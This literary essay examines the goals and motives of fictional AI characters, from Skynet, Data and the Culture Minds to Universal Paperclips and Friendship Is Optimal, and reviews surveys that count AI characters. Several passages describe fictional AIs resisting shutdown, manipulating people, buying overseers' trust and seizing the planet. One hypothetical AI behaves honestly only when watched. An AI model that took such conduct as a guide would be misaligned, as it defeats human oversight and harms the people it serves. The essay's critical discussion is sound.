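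Effective Altruism Forum contributor skluug found no such hatred in the dialogue. In the first film, the soldier Kyle Reese explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In the second film, the Terminator played by Arnold Schwarzenegger says that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August, and fights back when people panic and try to pull the plug. skluug concludes that this is instrumental convergence, and suspects that critics may be confusing the plot with that of *The Matrix*, where the machine does make an impassioned speech against humanity.

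As skluug argues, Skynet doesn't act out of hatred. It decides in a microsecond, which leaves little time for brooding, and the Terminators kill without any sign of anger. But the dialogue doesn't quite establish instrumental convergence, because neither Reese nor the Terminator mentions a further goal that survival would serve. The military built Skynet to control strategic defence, so it might want to stay on to keep defending the country. Or it might value its existence for its own sake, as a frightened animal appears to. One more line from Reese, saying that Skynet couldn't guard the country with its power off, would have settled the question.

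*The Final Reckoning* has the same gap. The Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals and plans to wait out the resulting war in a secure vault. The film explains this plan carefully but includes little about what the Entity would do with a planet without people. Audiences apparently don't need to know, because they recognise self-defence at once. That is also why Dennett could base a courtroom argument on it.

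Later *Terminator* films made Skynet more like a person. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI*, it has no gender until *Terminator Salvation*, where it appears on screen as a woman, and in *Terminator Genisys* it infects a man's body. skluug notes that the war against Skynet is a broadly fair fight and that the machines never do anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if humans stood no chance.

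### What the friends want

Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is stronger and quicker than people, but he says in the first episode that he would gladly give that up to be human. The ship's first officer calls him Pinocchio. For most of the series Data has no emotions, so he can't feel lonely or left out, which makes the wish puzzling. He pursues it as a long project, in which he paints, keeps a cat and tells bad jokes. Viewers find the goal easy to accept, perhaps because it is flattering that he wants what they already have.

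Samantha, in *Her*, starts out more human than Data but ends up less so. She is an operating system with a woman's voice, and she and a lonely writer called Theodore fall in love. At first she is curious, funny and jealous of women who have bodies. Later, when Theodore asks whether she talks to anyone else, she says she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She insists that this takes nothing away from her love for him.

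In *Her*, Samantha tells Theodore that she is in love with 641 other people, and soon afterwards she leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere she can't describe. The audience can understand the ending as an ordinary break-up in which one partner has outgrown the other. Her love is familiar, though no human could divide it among so many people.

The Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels are vast AIs that run the ships and artificial worlds of the Culture, a rich society without money. They could easily rule or ignore the people who live there, but mostly look after them. In interviews with Roberts (2014), Banks said that what readers take for the Culture's human values are more like "sentient values", and he listed intelligence, empathy, altruism and the relief of suffering. If he meant that any sentient mind would tend to share them, he was disagreeing with the orthogonality thesis.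 He didn't argue for this in the interviews, though he suggested that people might one day invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

Banks is more careful in the novels. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built with no trace of its makers' culture promptly "Sublimes", or leaves the physical universe. The Minds that stay and care about people do so partly because of how their makers built them. They also have tastes few people could share. In *Excession* (1996), their favourite pastime is imagining universes with different physical laws, which is close to Mason's guess that a real AI would prefer number theory to human affairs. But when Banks wants a Mind to move the reader, he gives it a human emotion. The Mind that runs the world in *Look to Windward* fought in a war centuries earlier and ends its own life because of the people it killed.

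Murderbot could also do a great deal of harm. It is a security robot that a company rents out, and it has secretly hacked the module that forced it to obey orders. It uses its freedom to watch soap operas. It protects its clients, at first largely to avoid discovery and later because it has become attached to them. It hates eye contact and doesn't want to be human. When the clients free it from the company and offer it a home, it slips away.

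Hamilton and Piper's *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature* describes a similar change in books such as Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot*. In the older "Pinocchio paradigm", artificial beings strive to become human or to win human approval, while the newer characters have identities of their own. Readers can still understand a wish for independence from humans, because teenagers want independence too, and people often want to be left alone to watch television.

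### Slaves and children

An AI character is a villain or a friend because of how it treats people, but either kind can be property. Nathan owns Ava, and a company owns Murderbot. Even Data has to fight for his freedom in the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", when a scientist who wants to dismantle him for research claims that he is Starfleet's property. His captain wins the hearing by arguing that a whole race of such androids would be slaves.

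In her chapter *Enslaved Minds* in the collection *AI narratives* (2020), Dihal places fictional robot uprisings within the long history of slave revolts. She observes that people who have lived at ease have done so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving machines minds raises ethical problems that giving them muscle power doesn't. A machine with a mind might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were.

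Her cases are *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels. In *Blade Runner*, the police hunt artificial workers called replicants who have escaped to Earth in search of longer lives. Near the end, the policeman who has been trying to kill their leader, Roy Batty, is hanging from a roof. Batty stands over him and tells him that to live in fear is "what it is to be a slave", then pulls him to safety. Batty has already murdered several people, including his maker, so neither "villain" nor "friend" describes him well.

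In a review of the collection, Henrickson (2020) quotes Dihal's conclusion that the uprising narrative is "not about the technology itself". In Dihal's view, it reflects much older stories about intelligent people whom others used as tools. In another chapter, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas argue that Homer's intelligent machines are already artificial slaves, ranked above an oar and below a human being. Mudede (2024) opens *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* with "Clear", a 1983 dance track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, in which he hears machines revolt, take over and erase everything human.

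This reading explains AM and Ava quite well, since both resent their confinement and turn on the people responsible. It explains Skynet less well, because Skynet is 25 days old when it attacks and never complains about its work. The Minds don't fit either, because they are in charge.

AI characters can also be children. Beth Singler's chapter in the same collection, *Artificial Intelligence and the Parent–Child Narrative*, examines how stories project human attributes onto machines, and the cultural assumptions that come with them. Computer scientists encouraged the comparison. *After the Machine Child* quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of simulating an adult's. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote of "mind children" that would grow from us, learn our skills and share our values.

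HAL has traces of a childhood. Clarke mentions "the fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood", when HAL learned English. In the film, as the astronaut disconnects it, HAL goes back to its first lessons and sings a song its instructor taught it.

In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a robot boy wants his adoptive mother to love him, so he searches for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio* to make him real. Casting an AI as a child gives writers ready-made motives, chiefly the wish for approval and later the wish to leave home. It also carries the hopeful assumption, visible in Moravec's phrase, that a good upbringing produces good values. But a machine may not start out with as much in common with its makers as a human child has with its parents.

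### When the machine stands for people

If Dihal is right about uprisings, the complaint about human-like motives may be misdirected. A writer who wants to discuss slavery has good reason to give robots the motives of slaves. Isabella Hermann, who studies AI in science fiction, applies the same reasoning more widely. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads *Ex Machina* as a film about "suppression and deception" in a world that men dominate. On that reading, Ava represents a captive woman, and her wish to escape doesn't have to be a plausible prediction about robots. The objection that a real machine wouldn't want to stand at an intersection misses the point, as would the objection that real pigs couldn't run the farm in *Animal Farm*.

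Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, draws on Hermann's later work, quoting her explanation that the central invention in a science fiction story has to be imaginable within the story but needn't be possible outside it. Grba concludes that fictional AI may supply metaphors for thinking about the human condition, but not valid forecasts, because it is drama for popular consumption. He also says that AI in science fiction often declines into cliché.

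*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) takes a more favourable view. It notes that "stories about AI are often not only about AI" and lists many other subjects they address, including colonialism, labour, memory and love.

Banks's own comments support this view. He told Roberts that the Culture books were "me at my most didactic", and described his relation to the society he invented as "La Culture: c'est moi". *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. The Minds are kind because Banks wanted to show a decent society with the power to defend itself, and a Mind that cared only about sand would not have served that purpose.

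Kubrick meant HAL's emotions as part of a forecast. In an interview quoted by Far Out Magazine, he said the HAL scenes were meant to convey the reality of a world that machines as intelligent as people would soon share, and that these machines would have "the same emotional potentialities" as human beings. The critics' complaint therefore applies to him directly, whatever else HAL may stand for.

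The metaphor explanation is also hard to refute, because readers can find a human meaning in almost any machine after the fact. Even the paperclip maximiser could stand for a company that pursues only profit. The explanation is worth testing only if it predicts something that narrative necessity doesn't. If stories need motives humans can understand, AI characters should have them whatever the story is about. If the motives serve a metaphor, they should match the story's human subject, so that machines want freedom in stories about labour and love in stories about marriage. The motives should also be less human when the writer has no such subject and is only trying to describe a future machine. Kubrick's HAL is evidence against that last prediction, but it is a single case.

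Another check is to replace the machine with a person and see how much of the story still works. Most of *R.U.R.* would work if the robots were serfs, and *Ex Machina* could be a thriller about a kidnapped woman. *Her* would lose Samantha's 641 simultaneous love affairs and Theodore's bewilderment at them, so Samantha isn't only a stand-in for a human girlfriend. The check identifies stories in which the machine works as a metaphor, but it can't show whether the writer chose the metaphor freely or fell back on it because nothing stranger would hold an audience.

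Testing narrative necessity, the idea that audiences need motives they can understand to follow a story, would require stories whose writers were interested in the machine itself. In the last chapter of *AI narratives*, Gabriel Recchia regrets that the ways real AI systems fail so rarely reach the screen, and he thinks writers are missing good storylines. Henrickson's review mentions one such failure, a program that has to keep a pancake in the air for as long as possible and does so by lobbing it. If audiences couldn't follow a film about that program, narrative necessity would gain some support. If they enjoyed it, the shortage of such films would need another explanation, possibly metaphor or habit.

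## Fiction that attempts goals alien to humans

John W. Campbell, who edited the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937, used to ask writers for a creature that thinks as well as a man, or better, "but not like a man". Isaac Asimov, who wrote for him, thought Stanley Weinbaum had managed this before Campbell became editor. In Weinbaum's "A Martian Odyssey" (1934), a stranded chemist named Jarvis crosses Mars with Tweel, a birdlike Martian. Tweel learns some English, but Jarvis can't make sense of Tweel's language. They follow a line of silica pyramids, some tens of thousands of years old, and find an animal building the latest one out of its own droppings. Later they watch barrel-shaped creatures tip cartloads of rubble under a grinding wheel, and some of the creatures step under the wheel themselves.

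The motives that drive the plot are more familiar. The barrel creatures attack because Jarvis has stolen their crystal, and Tweel stays beside him even though it could have escaped.

Campbell's demand was about how a character thinks, not what it wants. The sand-counting computer on Boracay plans much as a person would, and only its goal is strange. Tweel is closer to the reverse, a loyal travelling companion whose thoughts are baffling.

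Campbell also had firm but sometimes poor ideas about what his readers could follow. In 1967 he turned down Samuel Delany's novel *Nova* because he didn't think readers could relate to a Black main character. An editor's opinion is therefore weak evidence of what audiences will accept.

After writing "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried something similar with a human. *Vinge law*, a web page on writing very intelligent characters, reproduces Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or after they have become senile.

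Vinge later told Strange Horizons that realistic stories about post-human futures are very hard to write, partly because neither he nor his audience is post-human. His workarounds included a disaster that throws civilisation back to a simpler level and, in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a galaxy whose regions limit technological progress.

Yudkowsky's version of the rule is that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. Writers can get around this a little by planting the materials for a solution in an earlier chapter, or by taking months over a puzzle that the character solves in seconds. But the rule is about intelligence, and an example in *Vinge law* suggests that alien goals should be easier to write than superhuman minds. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Predicting that it will probably win doesn't take that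 skill, because everyone knows it is trying to win. Similarly, a writer who can't invent a superhuman plan can still say what the plan is for and show the result. It is therefore a little odd that writers have attempted superhuman minds more often than alien goals.

### Minds that nobody understands

In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at a research station above a planet-wide ocean and finds one colleague dead and the other two frightened. He later wakes to find Rheya, who killed herself years ago after he left her, in his room. The ocean has apparently produced her, along with visitors for the other men.

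Matthews (2023), in *The Alien, the Artificial, and the Extended*, quotes a character in Lem's *Solaris* who guesses at the ocean's method, suggesting that it found the men's buried memories and used them "as one uses a recipe or a blue-print". Nobody finds out whether Rheya is a gift, a punishment, an experiment or something like a reflex. Kelvin does conclude that the ocean "lived, thought and acted", and Matthews takes this as allowing readers to see some form of intention in it. Readers learn that the ocean probably has a mind, but nothing definite about what it wants.

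Lem's *Solaris* centers on Kelvin, whose guilt about Rheya would be just as gripping if a ghost had brought her back. When Steven Soderbergh filmed the novel in 2002, Lem, who had read reviews but hadn't seen the film, protested on his website that he had written about meeting something that human ideas can't capture. He said that was why he had called the book *Solaris* and not *Love in Outer Space*. A character in the novel makes a similar complaint about space exploration, telling Kelvin that people don't need other worlds and only want mirrors.

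Lem's protest describes the novel fairly. The book spends many pages on the history of "Solaristics", the failing science of the ocean, with its rival schools and catalogues of the shapes that rise from the surface. A reader can get absorbed in those pages without thinking about Rheya. But Lem also wrote the love story, so it's not surprising that film-makers used it.

Mason borrowed the arrangement for the AIs of *Void Star*. He says that the ocean's goals are sometimes partly clear, but that it and the scientists have no shared frame of reference. His own novel has three human protagonists, one of whom grew out of his boyhood frustration at forgetting most of what he saw. He also never states outright what has been happening. Only one character gets all the information, and she doesn't survive long afterwards. He prefers this because people seldom know everything happening around them,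 a reason that would apply equally to a novel without AIs.

In *Blindsight* (2006), Peter Watts tried to write aliens that were neither familiar nor incomprehensible. Matthews, who collected many science fiction authors' comments on writing other minds, quotes Watts as tired of "humans in rubber suits". Watts also thought it too easy to confront the audience with "a big black slab" and declare the aliens beyond understanding. He thought anything that evolved must obey certain natural laws, so a reader should be able to understand it to some extent.

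In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, a human crew approaches an alien vessel that calls itself Rorschach and answers them in fluent English. The crew's linguist comes to believe that it doesn't understand what it is saying. The creatures aboard turn out to be highly intelligent but not conscious. The human narrator, Siri Keeton, is fairly remote himself. He lost half his brain to surgery as a child and makes his living reporting on experts whose work he doesn't fully understand.

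Readers discussing convincing aliens often mention *Blindsight*, and one contributor to the forum thread *[SEQ RERUN] Points of Departure* calls its aliens some of the most alien they have encountered. But the characters form a theory of why the aliens are hostile. Human broadcasts are full of talk about selves and feelings, and to a mind without either, a signal that takes effort to decode and contains nothing useful looks like an attack. The aliens' motive is therefore self-defence, as it is for Skynet. Their kind of mind is alien, but they share the goal of survival with readers and every other animal. Watts's rule more or less guarantees this, because evolution gives its products an interest in survival, but the rule wouldn't constrain a machine whose makers had set its goal directly.

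The person who started that thread was unsure how to judge alienness. They had trouble predicting the robots in *Battlestar Galactica*, but if unpredictability were the test, the least human characters would be people with severe mental illness. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat unpredictability as a sign of an alien goal. Another contributor complains that nearly every attempt produces a "virtue ethicist" with weird virtues, meaning a character who acts from traits like honour or loyalty, only stranger. These are a few readers' opinions, though the complaint fits many fictional warrior races.

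The Presger, an alien species in Ann Leckie's Imperial Radch series, never appear in its first three novels, which began with *Ancillary Justice* in 2013. Humans have an uneasy treaty with them after a terrible war. *The Aliens Are Us* (Lichfield, Adams and Brooks, 2016) uses them as an example of aliens whose motives are unfathomable, if they have any. In the main essay, Lichfield, a journalist, argues that such aliens stop being agents and become props, "as incomprehensible and unpredictable as wild animals or winter storms".

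Leckie's trilogy includes an alien whose motives are completely opaque, but its protagonist, an AI named Breq, has one of the oldest motives in literature. Breq used to be a warship with thousands of bodies and now has only one. She wants revenge on the ruler who made her shoot an officer she loved.

Leckie's later novel *Translation State* (2023) moves a little closer to the Presger, though they stay out of sight. It is partly narrated by Qven, one of the human-looking beings that the Presger make so that they can talk to people. Qven is very strange in some respects and sees little wrong with eating one's peers. But Qven's problem is that others have arranged a future Qven doesn't want, which any teenager would understand.

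Lichfield and colleagues put the Ariekei of China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011) in the same class as the Presger, but this is less convincing. The Ariekei's language is nearly impossible for humans to speak, but the plot depends on their becoming addicted to a new ambassador's voice, and addiction is familiar to readers.

Miéville handled this more cleverly in the earlier *Perdido Street Station* with the Weaver, a huge spider that perceives reality as a web and acts to make the pattern more beautiful. Matthews compares its speech, which drifts in and out of sense, to an old radio passing over a station. Readers understand what sort of thing the Weaver wants, because people also like beautiful patterns. But they can't predict what it will find beautiful next, so they can't tell whether it is about to help someone or maim them. Readers learn far more about the Weaver's motives than about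 those of the ocean in *Solaris*, yet the Weaver is still frightening.

Opacity of this kind can make a very good novel, but it can't provide an example of an alien goal. The ocean might be pursuing something no human has ever wanted, or it might be lonely. A reader can always fill in a human motive, as with Bartleby, so anyone who counts alien goals in fiction has to guess whether to include the ocean.

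### A machine that lectures

Lem tried the opposite approach in *Golem XIV* (1981), in which the machine talks at length. The Pentagon builds it to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scientists. In the first lecture it tells them that evolution serves the genetic code and that organisms, including people, are only the code's way of getting copied. In a later one it says that it has no personality, though it can adopt one for its listeners' convenience. It also describes levels of intelligence above its own, separated by gaps that a mind may not survive crossing, and it eventually stops speaking.

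No human character is really central to this book. What little drama there is consists of an AI talking down to an audience it will soon stop addressing. One scholar provides a foreword, and another provides an afterword that reviews possible explanations for the AI's silence.

The reader does learn roughly what Golem wants, which is to keep becoming more intelligent. Bostrom lists this as an instrumental goal, but Golem seems to want it for its own sake. The goal is hardly alien, since many scholars have wanted to get away from everybody and think. Golem's departure is also similar to Samantha's in *Her*, though it involves no romance.

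Golem also runs into Vinge's problem. Readers will accept a novelist's word for what a computer wants, but they can check the claim that its thoughts are far beyond ours when the novelist supplies forty pages of them. Golem's thoughts are impressive, but they are Lem's. He had already mocked evolution's workmanship in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays under his own name. Golem's superiority therefore has to rest on what it declines to explain, which leaves it opaque where it would be most interesting.

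### Goals that fit in a sentence

Lichfield imagines a book in which humans and aliens are colonising the same planet and take turns narrating chapters. The aliens' values are "orthogonal" to ours, so nobody can evaluate one set in terms of the other. He suspects the alien chapters would seem like "the fictional equivalent of white noise", and asks whether anyone would want to read them.

The worry about incomprehensible minds is reasonable, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis a goal can be alien to humans and still be one they can evaluate. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips, for example, humans can tell how well it is doing and why the goal is bad for them. Adams comes near this idea in her reply to Lichfield, where she suggests aliens like microbes, which only feed and reproduce. Their motives would not be human ones, but readers could still understand them.

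The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction by the pseudonymous Iceman, has one of the clearest goals in the genre, which is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. A programmer named Hanna builds it to run the official online game, and it takes the form of the show's ruler, Princess Celestia. It works out that it can best achieve its goal if people upload their minds into the game and live there as ponies. It may not upload them without their consent, so it becomes extremely persuasive. Eventually it takes the Earth apart for materials. When it reaches other planets, it also uses intelligent beings as materials if they don't meet its definition of "human".

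In *Friendship is Optimal*, an AI's goal is to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies." Most of this goal is what people hope a powerful AI would have. Only the ponies are alien, and they are there solely because of a licensing deal with a toy company. The AI bears no one any malice, and David is happy living as a pony. Readers may wonder whether they would accept the same life, which gives the story a grip that a hostile machine couldn't. The offer is tempting because the AI tries to satisfy human values.

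The essayist Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) has almost no ordinary human interest, and the people in it are mostly unnamed technicians who miss warning signs. A large model that a company is training has read a lot of text about AI and comes across the paperclip maximiser, nicknamed Clippy after the old Microsoft Office assistant. The model considers whether it might be Clippy. This is unlikely, but a Clippy that took over the world would collect such an enormous reward that even a tiny chance of being one outweighs everything else, so the model starts behaving like Clippy.

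Readers see each step of that reasoning, and the machine's goal is a number in its own training process. No character holds their interest, but they may well keep reading to find out whether the events could happen. Branwen encourages this by linking his plot points to real machine learning papers, which probably works best on people who already follow the field.

### Playing *Universal Paperclips*

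In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that consists almost entirely of text, numbers and buttons. The player takes the role of the paperclip maximiser. At first the only useful button makes one paperclip per click. The player sets the price at which the public buys the clips, and spends the money on wire and on machines that make clips automatically.

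The game has no face or voice, and humans appear only as a level of public demand and a quantity called trust. The player needs trust to add processors and memory. It rises as the clip count passes certain milestones, and the player can also earn it by doing people favours. Curing baldness earns more trust than curing cancer. Late in the first stage, the player can also buy trust by giving cash to the supervisors.

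Then a project called the HypnoDrones becomes available, which requires a great deal of trust that the player has been saving up. When the project is complete, the controls for price and marketing disappear because there are no customers any more. The game doesn't show what has happened to them. It now displays the Earth's available matter, roughly six octillion grams, and the player builds drones and factories to turn it into wire and the wire into clips. Later, the player launches self-replicating space probes. Some of these drift away from the goal and turn against the rest, so the player has to equip the loyal ones to fight.

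A person who plays Universal Paperclips for an evening understands instrumental convergence without needing an explanation. By running short of each, the player discovers the usefulness of money, computing power, human goodwill, raw materials and protection from copies with altered goals. Most of these correspond to something on Bostrom's list. A player who runs out of wire knows at once why it matters, so no writer has to stage a blackout, as on Boracay, to show it.

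The player does all this without caring about paperclips. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained how this is possible in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A golfer has no use for a ball in a hole and could put it there by hand, but adopts both the aim and the awkward rules because they make the activity possible. C. Thi Nguyen developed the idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), arguing that players can take on a goal temporarily for the sake of the struggle and drop it afterwards. Making paperclips can therefore serve as a goal as well as checkmate does, provided the struggle is good.

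Lantz therefore doesn't need a character like the technician on Boracay to carry the story. If anyone does, it is the player, who is motivated by wanting the next upgrade rather than by sympathy. The player may realise only later that the project he was impatient to finish was the end of human civilisation.

The game also makes plain that its machine doesn't value survival for its own sake. Near the end, with the universe nearly used up, the defeated probes send messages offering the player exile in a new world, where there would be more to do. A player who refuses can keep making clips to the last one by dismantling the probes, the factories and finally the computer's own processors and memory for material. The count stops at 30 septendecillion, and nothing is left that could want a paperclip. No comparable scene shows whether Skynet or the Entity values survival for its own sake.

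Universal Paperclips reproduces the reasoning of an agent with an alien goal very well, but players learn almost nothing about what it would be like to be that agent, if it is like anything. They keep clicking for human reasons, out of curiosity and the pleasure of watching a number grow. Frank Lantz, the game's designer, introduces a new mechanism whenever the old one gets dull. A real maximiser wouldn't need that, because it couldn't get bored with paperclips. Players can also quit whenever they want.

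*Universal Paperclips* shows that an audience will follow an alien goal for hours without a sympathetic character. This counts against the view that audiences need motives humans can understand. The better defense of that view is that the game's technique doesn't transfer to film, which can't make its audience pursue the goal by pressing a button. A weaker defense is that a game isn't a narrative. *Universal Paperclips* might not be one by Fludernik's definition, but it has a beginning, a betrayal, a war and an ending, and people who call AI stories misleading are hardly worried about whether the stories meet a definition.

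### Strange narrators

Matthews quotes Adrian Tchaikovsky, who has written spider and octopus characters, on "a gravitational pull" toward making things more human, since that is easier both to write and to understand. Vinge deliberately gave in to this pull in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose aliens are packs of doglike animals, each pack forming a single mind. He chose dogs because readers already know how they behave alone and in groups, so he didn't have to explain it.

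Leckie found Breq difficult to write because a ship that sees through hundreds of bodies at once takes in far too much for one paragraph. Describing all of it would have confused readers, but keeping to one body would have left out what interested her about the character. She made the ship a first-person narrator that moves among what its different bodies see and what its officers feel.

Greg Egan says he looks at things from his characters' perspective and asks what their problems would be. In his *Diaspora*, people who live as software are used to copying and editing themselves, and worry more about theoretical physics. Readers have no experience of this, but Egan thinks any reasonably empathetic person can relate to characters whose priorities make sense in their circumstances. By that standard, readers could also relate to the sand-counter once they knew its goal. But Egan's characters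 care about physics because it might help them escape a cosmic disaster, and readers understand this priority because they would want to escape too.

Martha Wells told an interviewer that she had seen many fictional AIs who wanted to become human, like Data, and that she wrote Murderbot partly to get away from them and from AIs bent on revenge. Murderbot wants to be left alone, which is also a human motive.

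Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, set most of *Crystal Society* (2016) inside a robot called Socrates. Several minds share the robot's body, each with a single purpose, such as safety, knowledge or growth, and they bargain over what it does next. The narrator, Face, is one of these minds, and her stated final goal is to understand human beings and have all of them adore her. She is the main character, and the human scientists have supporting roles.

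Face is a good choice because she has to study people closely, so she can explain what they are doing and why it puzzles her. A mind that cared only about growth would have little reason to describe people at all. Face wants everyone to adore her. Plenty of humans want that too, but she wants nothing else, not even comfort or friendship, and she is kind only when it raises her standing. A reader could finish several chapters thinking of her as a vain but likeable person, and would learn something from noticing the mistake.

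In Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015), a starship carrying some two thousand people to another star narrates most of the story. Devi, its chief engineer, has told it to write an account of the voyage, and it isn't good at this at first. It doesn't know what to leave out, and it distrusts metaphors. It settles on following Devi's daughter, Freya, who becomes the main human character. Matthews notes that Robinson uses "we" for the ship to show that it is a collection of AIs.

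The ship has an unusual voice but a familiar motive. People gave it the job of looking after them, and over the years it develops something like love for them, which it explains as a way of paying attention. Its motive is similar to that of the reef's guardian from Boracay, though its prose is better. Like Tawada's polar bear, the ship makes an ordinary human habit look odd, in this case telling stories, while wanting something most readers would approve of.

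### Too tidy a goal

The maximiser in *Universal Paperclips* and the pony princess in *Friendship Is Optimal* have the plainest alien goals of the machines in these stories. Each goal can be stated in a sentence, which helps the audience remember it while following the rest of the story. That simplicity may misrepresent real AI, because it assumes a programmer typed the goal in, and developers of present-day systems mostly don't do that. They train a system on examples and reward the behaviour they like, and even they may be unable to describe briefly what the system ends up pursuing.

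Branwen's story comes closest to giving an AI an untidy goal, since nobody gave his model the goal of being Clippy, but the goal it ends up with is still tidy and has a ready-made name. Harms's committee is messier as a whole, though each member has a neatly defined purpose. In *Universal Paperclips*, the rebel probes are the untidy element, and the game never explains what they want.

A sand-counting AI produced by training might be much harder to write. If its developers had rewarded it whenever an inspector accepted its count, it might have learned to care about sand, about counts that look right, or about inspectors. It might count dry grains eagerly, count wet ones only when someone was watching, and include some crushed shell. If the technician offered to move the count to another machine, it might accept one day and lock the door the next. Viewers would probably decide that it was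 lying or had gone mad.

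## Counts of AI characters across many works

To find out how rare alien goals are in fiction, someone would have to record what the AI wants in each of a large number of works. A few memorable exceptions, such as *Universal Paperclips*, aren't enough. Several research teams have collected the works, but they were studying other questions and didn't record what the AIs want.

### Hopes, fears and bodies

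In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works and sorted the ideas in them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will fulfil their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising".

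The survey's 300 works include non-fiction as well as stories. Cave and Dihal cite sources as varied as the *Argonautica* (a Greek epic with a bronze giant), Disney's *Big Hero 6*, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and the Unabomber's manifesto. The collection is useful for finding out what ideas exist, but much less useful for estimating how often each appears in fiction.

The bigger difficulty is that the categories describe what humans hope and fear rather than what the AI wants. On Boracay, the frightened computer, the resentful one, the reef's guardian and the sand-counter would all go under "uprising" because they all lock out the technician. The other categories have the same problem. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about humans becoming redundant, but the robots' own goal is to keep people safe, which they do so thoroughly that they leave people nothing to do.

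The Royal Society based its findings on workshops with more than 150 experts, and notes that these findings aren't a systematic review of the research. It reports a strong tendency to give fictional AI a human shape, and offers three explanations. People in the West generally think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs, such as C-3PO's translating in *Star Wars*. Finally, film and television need bodies to show on screen.

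Exceptions include the Minds of Banks's Culture novels and E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a vast machine and worship it until it breaks down.

A human shape is also poor evidence of a human motive. Skynet has no body for most of the Terminator films but still wants to survive, and a robot with a friendly face could have a motive few humans would understand, such as wanting to count sand.

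An analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Software can search far more films than a person could watch, but a search for recurring motifs could easily miss Skynet's motive, which takes up only a few lines of dialogue.

### A sample of 115 machines

In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the claim about frequency, because they coded individual characters. With the help of six critics and a novelist from Japan's science fiction writers' association, they chose 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, so Hollywood doesn't dominate the sample.

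Two experts then scored the AIs on features such as friendliness, consciousness and human shape, using five steps from 0 to 1. An AI shaped like an animal, for example, got 0.25 for human shape. The experts' scores agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A statistical method for grouping similar cases divided the AIs into four types, with these average scores:

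| Type | Number of AIs | Consciousness | Human shape | Friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

Only 40 per cent of the AIs belong to the human type, less than the Royal Society's emphasis on humanoids might suggest. This may be partly because novels don't need actors. But 97 of the 115 belong to types with high average scores for consciousness, so the AIs in this sample seem to have inner lives more often than human bodies.

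The human type may also be in decline. In the article's table, it falls from 32 of 74 AIs (43%) in 1946–1995 to 7 of 29 (24%) in 1996–2019, while the infrastructure type rises from 14 of 74 (19%) to 11 of 29 (38%). However, the article's text gives different totals for the two periods, so the trend needs checking.

The types are a confusing guide to motives. HAL is a "buddy", and Skynet belongs to a type with an average friendliness of 0.82. Osawa and colleagues also recorded each AI's task, which is the closest thing in their data to a motive. The most common task was housework for the human type and managing facilities for the infrastructure type. But people assign these tasks, and many plots begin when the machine starts wanting something else.

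Osawa and colleagues chose the AIs in a way that also rules out any estimate of frequency. When several AIs were alike, they kept the original, so a vengeful computer copied in two hundred novels would appear once. They also accepted obscure works if the AI was unusual. Because both rules favour strange machines, critics of fictional AI would have fairly strong support if someone coded these 115 AIs for final goals and found hardly any alien ones.

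### Friendlier robots in Japan

The Royal Society's findings mainly concern the English-speaking West, but its report includes a short comparison with Japan. Fictional AI in Japan usually has a body too, but it is more often a friend or tool than a slave or servant. British media tend to illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, while the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a blue robot cat.

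A friendly robot can still have a familiar goal. Doraemon looks after a hapless schoolboy and loves pancakes filled with bean paste. The giant robot Tetsujin 28, from a 1956 manga, is perhaps further from human motives, because it has none of its own and obeys whoever holds the remote control.

Osawa and colleagues took 55 of their AIs from Japan and 52 from the United States. The other countries they list are Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic. They warn that some results may reflect a Japanese cultural background. The list also omits China, India, Africa and Latin America, so the sample can't support generalisations about fiction worldwide.

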